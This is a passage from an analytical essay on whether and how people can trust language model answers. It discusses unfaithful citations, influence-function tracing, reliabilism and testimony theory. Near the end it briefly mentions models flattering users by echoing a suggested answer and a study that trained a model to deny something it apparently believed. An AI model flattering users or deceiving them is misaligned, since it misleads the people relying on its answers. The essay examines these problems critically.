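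Later tests found similar problems. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues reported that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from the sources it cited. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters judged four assistants' answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Newer versions of all these products are available and may do better.

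A model may also answer from its weights and then attach a page that supports the claim but didn't influence the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Jonas Wallat and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation and report that up to 57% of citations in their tests were unfaithful. This matters little to a user who reads the page, because the page itself becomes her reason for believing the claim. But a user who trusts the citation without opening it is assuming that the page informed the answer, which may not be true.

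Reading the cited page does not establish that it is right. Lena's assistant correctly cited the museum's official website, but the website was out of date. Lena also can't tell from that page what she would have learned from others, since the assistant chose which pages to show her.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

When a model answers without searching, an auditor might look for the source in its training text. Researchers have tried to find it with influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

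influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here gₐ is the change to the weights that raises the answer's log-probability fastest, and g_d is the same for the document. H measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in each direction, so H⁻¹ scales down changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The influence is positive if training on the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

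In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential documents often shared the output's theme rather than its wording. Influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

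The training documents that influence a model's answer are often not the ones that state it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) compared an influence-tracing method with ordinary text search. Text search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. An auditor can therefore use text search to find evidence for an answer and influence tracing to investigate what caused the model to give it.

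Common facts are also harder to trace to individual training documents. If 1,000 documents state that Vienna is the capital of Austria, removing one changes almost nothing, so each has little influence even though together they explain the answer. Even an accurate list of influential documents shows only what shaped the weights during training, not which computation used those weights to produce the answer or whether the documents were true.

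### Trusting a record of success

An auditor who has neither a proof nor a good source can still ask how often the system has been right. In *Grounds for Trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) developed this idea into computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, even if the process is essentially opaque. They gave four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. The table applies these grounds to a weather simulation and to a language model, though they fit the language model less well.

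| Ground | Weather simulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Engineers check that the program solves its equations and compare its forecasts with measurements | Engineers can compare answers with known ones, but there are no equations about the subject to check |
| Robustness | Simulations with different assumptions agree | Other models agree, though they learned from much the same text |
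| History of successes and failures | Past forecasts | Past answers, often from an earlier version |
| Expert knowledge | Meteorologists judge whether a forecast is plausible | Specialists judge answers in their own field |

The main objection is that past success may not extend to new kinds of question. Suppose a model got 950 of 1,000 test questions right. If the next question comes from the same source as the test, the model's chance of answering it correctly is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. Now suppose 900 of the test questions were easy and the model got them all right, but it got only 50 of the 100 hard ones. A user who asks only hard questions should expect it to be right half the time. The test results give no estimate for kinds of question that the test left out. Choosing which group a new question belongs to is the generality problem again.

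Durán and Formanek could answer that history is only one of their grounds, and that experts can judge whether a new case resembles the old ones. This is reasonable for a weather simulation, whose equations indicate which conditions it covers. Resemblance is harder to judge for a language model, since a change of wording can turn right answers into wrong ones, as Yildirim and Paul found with GPT-4.

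A useful record also has to include failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of those. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model did not solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model does much better in algebra than in geometry, for example, or how much to trust its next unchecked proof.

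Independent tests avoid this problem by choosing the questions in advance. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several AI systems ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published referees' reports on the solutions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called the systems useful but deeply flawed assistants. The test dates from June 2026, before OpenAI's autumn results, so its findings may not apply to the newer model, and the newer model's successes do not show that the older systems were better than the test found.

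Any such record covers only questions whose answers somebody could check. It is the weakest evidence in cases people cannot check, such as the diamond in the vault, which are where they would most like to rely on a model. Even on familiar questions, a success rate does not show which answers are wrong.

### A witness or an instrument

Much of what people know comes from testimony, which means being told. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) uses an example to introduce the main dispute about testimony. If an honest and well-informed friend tells you that the main road is closed, you are justified in believing her. But suppose you hear it from a new neighbour you know nothing about. Reductionists hold that you need positive reasons to think the neighbour reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that you may believe him as long as you have no reason for doubt.

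A language model resembles a witness in some ways. Its output reads as a claim, a user can ask follow-up questions, and it learned mostly from things people wrote. If it counts as a witness, an anti-reductionist might say a new user may believe it without first checking its record.

The usual reasons for trusting strangers apply poorly to a model. The philosopher Richard Moran argued that a speaker who tells someone something offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. A neighbour who says a road is closed can be embarrassed or blamed if it turns out to be open. A model loses nothing by being wrong, although the company that runs it might accept responsibility on its behalf. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist about testimony, argues that a hearer must assess whether a speaker is sincere as well as competent, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a system that may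 have no beliefs. Those who think that a model's outputs lack meaning would add that it has not told the user anything.

DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but not a credible ordinary testifier according to any of the main theories of testimony. This is odd because people normally take experts to be especially good testifiers. It makes more sense if being an expert depends mainly on competence, which tests can measure, while being a testifier also requires a relationship with the hearer.

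The alternative is to treat the model as an instrument, whose sincerity doesn't matter. People trust a thermometer because someone has compared its readings with known temperatures, and they trust it only within the range it was built for. This approach fits computational reliabilism well, and it doesn't justify a new user in trusting an untested model.

However, a thermometer measures one quantity over a stated range, while a language model responds to questions on almost any subject, often just as fluently when it does not have the answer. A thermometer's reading also does not depend on what its owner hopes to see, whereas a model may answer "Salzburg" because the user suggested it. Cooney and colleagues even trained a model to deny something it apparently believed. Calibrating a model therefore involves checking for flattery and deception, as people normally do with a witness.

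The choice between the two comparisons makes little practical difference to a reductionist, who requires evidence of reliability before trust in either case. It matters more to an anti-reductionist, who has to decide whether a model deserves the trust she would give the neighbour. The neighbour lives on the same street and will want to be believed next time, so she has some reason to expect the truth from him even without a track record. A user who knows nothing about a model's tests has no comparable reason to believe the model.
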